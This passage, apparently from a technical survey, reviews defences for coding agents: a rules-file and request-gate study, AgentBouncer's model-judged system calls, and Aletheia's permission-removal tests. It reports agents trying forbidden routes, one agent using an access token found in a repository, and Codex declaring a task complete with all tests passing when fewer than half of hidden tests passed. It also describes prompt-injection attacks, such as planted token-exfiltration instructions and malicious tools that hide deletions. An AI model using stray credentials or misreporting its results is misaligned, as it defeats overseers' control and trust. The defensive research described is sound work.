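Three of the agents also met four boundaries:

- a refused web endpoint next to an old route marked "do not use"
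- an expired credential next to a more powerful token and a destructive administrative route
- a planted instruction to send a token to an outside service
- a recommendation to install an invented package

For these tests, Dhuri added a sentence about the relevant boundary to the rules file. A program called the *gate* checked each request to the mock web service against a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones. The package test had no gate.

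Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the file and 2 with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, the agent sent a forbidden request that reached the service, which refused 3 of them.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file reduced crossings. For the three web boundaries, Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script put all of those runs behind the gate. The ungated runs used only the neutral file. There were also only 15 runs per condition at each boundary, too few to tell whether the difference between 2 attempts and 3 is more than chance.

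One result suggests that the file may have changed the agent's behaviour, which Dhuri treats as a question for the next study. In all five runs of one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, the agent tried to use the token once, but the gate blocked the attempt, so the token never reached the service.

The clearest finding is that models can interpret the same instruction very differently. One line of the file required any operation that might be repeated to check a special key first, to prevent a duplicate payment, for example. Codex applied this to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex's own tests passed and it reported that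 the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

Codex's reading was defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. A gate's decision doesn't depend on which model made the request. But the gate's success here is unsurprising, because Dhuri could list every forbidden route in advance. A developer protecting a known credentials file can also list what to forbid, but one who wants to stop "harmful deletions" in general can't.

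### Judging each system call

Fixed limits are hardest to write when the same access is right for one task and harmful in another. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) addresses this by using a model to judge system calls. The system pauses a program's requests to open files, start programs or manage processes before the kernel carries them out. A proxy also pauses network requests and decrypts them so the system can check the full address and contents.

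For each request, AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision in the same session and then checks a fixed profile of 60 allow entries for things such as system programs and shared libraries. If neither decides the request, a language model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for it and the requested access. The model judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. The less necessary the access looks, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. A refusal blocks only that request, so the rest of the program can continue.

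Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods to make 340 attacks on an agent fixing real software bugs. In one example, a tool advertised as a patch checker also deleted a system file. The tool call did not show the deletion, which was the only step that appeared harmful.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
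|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| Hand-written rules on tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

The hand-written rules, from an earlier system called AgentSpec, did well mostly because one of them blocked every use of Python. That rule stopped many malicious scripts, but it also kept the agent from running ordinary tests. The rules failed to stop 89.41% of attacks that used malicious tools, whose calls looked harmless.

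The fixed profile stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless, because it had no entry that let the agent write to the project. A fixed sandbox can permit those writes, as Codex's `workspace-write` mode does.

AgentBouncer consulted its model for an average of 7.8 of 28,167 decisions per task. The average task still took 108 seconds instead of 60, and the model calls added about a third of a cent to its cost. The delay is acceptable for work a developer leaves running, but more noticeable when someone is waiting for each result.

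In the dependency update, a system like this could refuse the clean-up script's deletion and let the other tests finish. It would probably be less reliable at blocking access to the credentials file. Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that don't look clearly malicious on their own, such as reading a potentially sensitive file. In one data-theft attack, the model usually allowed the read but refused every attempt to send the contents elsewhere.

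The model can also lack necessary information. Its input showed that a program was trying to write to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a terminal opens, but not what the program would write, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded. Attacks that put false instructions in the task description succeeded twice as often as the others, 14.12% against 7.06%, because the model uses that description to make its decision. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, so the rates may differ for Codex or Claude Code.

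### Finding out which permissions a task needs

Another approach is to remove a permission and see whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that come with repositories. Some of these files contain requests for access the task doesn't need.

In the Aletheia example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file tells it to upload an archive to another machine first. Aletheia uses a language model to translate that instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine. It then runs the task once with all three permissions and once with each one removed, starting from a fresh copy of the project every time. The agent receives the same instructions in every run, and only the sandbox changes.

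A permission is unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

- The finished program passes the functional tests with the full set of permissions.
- It also passes with that permission removed.
- Removing the permission really reduced what the agent could reach.

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

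Shi and colleagues flagged an instruction file if it asked for at least one unnecessary permission. They flagged all 314 malicious files in their test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because every test used the same small renaming task. That task needs no network access and no files outside the project, so nearly any request to upload data or read credentials would be unnecessary. Most of the harmless files probably raised no alarm because they asked for little beyond the access the task already had. In a task such as publishing a package, some uploads would be legitimate, so unnecessary ones would be harder to identify. Shi and colleagues also stress that an unnecessary permission isn't proof of malice, since it may support other work in the same project.

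A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason. A developer also can't assume that permissions that proved unnecessary one at a time are safe to remove together. If an agent has two editing tools, it can finish the task when one is removed, but not when both are.

The method can still guide someone setting up a sandbox by hand. In the dependency update, the container could install the package and run the tests without git credentials, so the developer can withhold the credentials until the push. The developer can also run the tests once with the network off and, if they pass, leave it off for that step.
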